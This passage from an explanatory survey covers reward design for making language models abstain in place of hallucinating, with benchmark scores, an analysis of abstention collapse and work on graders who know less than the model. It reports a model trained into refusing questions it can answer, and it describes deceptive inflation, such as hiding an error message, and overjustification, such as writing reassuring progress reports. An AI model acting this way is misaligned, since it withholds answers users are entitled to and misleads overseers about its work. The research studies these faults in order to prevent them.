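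Questions about obscure facts were the hardest. The next table gives scores for a 30-billion-parameter model, averaged over thresholds t from 0 to 0.9. A correct answer earns 1 − t, an error loses t, and an abstention earns 0, so a model that never answered would score 0.

| Benchmark | Ordinary reward | RLCR, with an external rule for abstaining | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.222 | 0.218 | 0.258 |
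| AA-Omniscience | −0.198 | −0.173 | −0.015 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | −0.309 | −0.311 | −0.132 |

RLEC did best on all three, but on the last two it still scored worse than it would have by not answering. When it had to answer every question in SimpleQA-Verified, it got 8.3% right. Over all eight benchmarks, RLEC scored higher than RLCR with the 30-billion-parameter model but lower with the 4-billion-parameter one.

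### Refusing questions the model can answer

A model penalized for errors may stop answering altogether, and the evidence on this risk is mixed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. *TruthRL* kept a useful level of abstention with a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for errors. But *KARL* (2026) warns that the same three rewards can lead a model to abstain on everything, at which point all responses in a group earn 0 and learning stops.

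Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how this can happen even to a model that knows many answers. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 20% chance on the rest, with 1 point for a correct answer, −3 for an error and 0 for a refusal. Answering the easy questions earns 0.6 on average, and answering the hard ones loses 2.2. The ideal policy answers only the easy half and averages 0.3. Answering everything averages −0.8, so refusing more often across all questions raises the score even before the model has learned to tell easy questions from hard ones.

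The shift is hard to reverse. If the model answers with probability a, the gradient on its tendency to answer contains the factor a(1 − a). This factor is about 250 times smaller at a = 0.001 than at a = 0.5, because a model that rarely answers has few chances to learn that answering earns more reward. Many trainers add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should pull it back, but the same factor weakens that pull. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.8 towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

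Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on short factual questions. Within ten updates, the model's median probability of answering 500 questions it could answer reliably fell from essentially 1 to below 0.01 in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control experiment that removed only the hard questions' reward signal, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates and recovered only after more than 6,000.

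Che and colleagues made collapse likely by choosing a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points and by restricting the first token to a choice between answering and refusing. The model trained by He and colleagues also has abstention as an action, but it did not collapse, possibly because many of its training prompts had low thresholds, at which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

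Group-relative training can also have the opposite effect. If only one of eight responses gives an answer, dividing by the standard deviation makes its advantage about +2.6 when it is right and −2.6 when it is wrong, whatever the penalty. This unintentionally sets the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right. Training then favours answering a question with a 60% chance of success, even though a penalty of 3 makes the average reward for answering −0.6.

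One remedy is to make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. *TIAR* (2026) gives an abstention a reward of 1 if all the model's attempts at the question fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, first estimates how often the model answers each question correctly without the option to abstain, then gives abstentions a smaller reward on easier questions. It also adjusts the reward during training if the model abstains too often or too rarely. Both methods use the grader's hidden answers to distinguish abstentions on questions the model can't answer from abstentions on questions it can.

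Che and colleagues recommend not letting the model abstain during training. The model must answer every question and also learns a confidence, as in RLCR but with twice the weight on correctness. Developers apply the threshold for abstaining only when they deploy the model. With this method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 98%, with an accuracy of 94%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so the results don't show that the model would state it equally well in words.

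Whichever method trainers use, they can watch for collapse by tracking how often the model answers a fixed set of questions it is known to get right.

### What developers report

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 work, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, lists two versions of GPT-5 that answered 46% and 44% of SimpleQA questions correctly and hallucinated on 49% and 52%, so either version could have abstained on only about one question in twenty.

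Later reports are more encouraging. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September 2026, names factuality among the main advances of the GPT-6 models. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a then-unreleased Google model had a 4.2% hallucination rate in the November update of AA-Omniscience. This was the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so the model had not simply refused to answer. The benchmarks differ, so the 4.2% is not directly comparable with GPT-5's figures. Readers also cannot infer from such results which rewards the developers used, since a lower rate can come from more knowledge, more abstention or better use of search.

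### Graders that know less than the model

The grader should still be well informed, because a penalty for errors works only if the grader can recognise them. Suppose the grader of the bridge question cannot look up the year, and approves of any confident answer 80% of the time and of an abstention 20% of the time. Any year stated confidently then gets an average reward of 0.8, whether or not it is correct. Even a model that could give the right year would get no more reward for it than for a wrong one, and a larger penalty would not help because the grader could not tell which answers deserve it.

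Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for training on human feedback, where people's judgements supply the reward. They model an evaluator who sees only part of what the policy did and forms beliefs about the rest. Training then favours whatever the evaluator believes went well, and they prove conditions under which this must produce at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy makes its performance look better than it is, as when a coding agent hides an error message. In *overjustification*, it sacrifices real performance to make a good impression, as when an agent writes reassuring progress reports instead of finishing the task.

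If trainers know what the evaluator can't see and account for it, the feedback is sometimes enough to recover the true reward, apart from a constant that makes no difference. Lang and colleagues show that in other realistic cases, several different rewards fit the feedback equally well, and more of the same feedback would not identify the right one.

The direct solution is to give the evaluator more information. *RLHS* (2025) does this with *hindsight feedback*, in which evaluators judge advice after seeing a simulation of what happened next. For example, a shopper may be happy to hear that a television has a certain feature, but much less happy after learning that it doesn't. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, policies trained on hindsight feedback were significantly more useful than those trained on immediate reactions, and users remained highly satisfied. There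 was also some evidence that the benefit carried over to other tasks.

The rating depends on an outcome the policy cannot see, so sound advice will sometimes be rated poorly because of bad luck. This averages out if each simulated outcome occurs as often as it would in reality. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

An evaluator who eventually learns when the bridge opened must also decide how to score a guess. The model's first choice will be right 40% of the time. Whether training favours that guess over "I don't know" depends on how heavily the evaluator penalises wrong answers.
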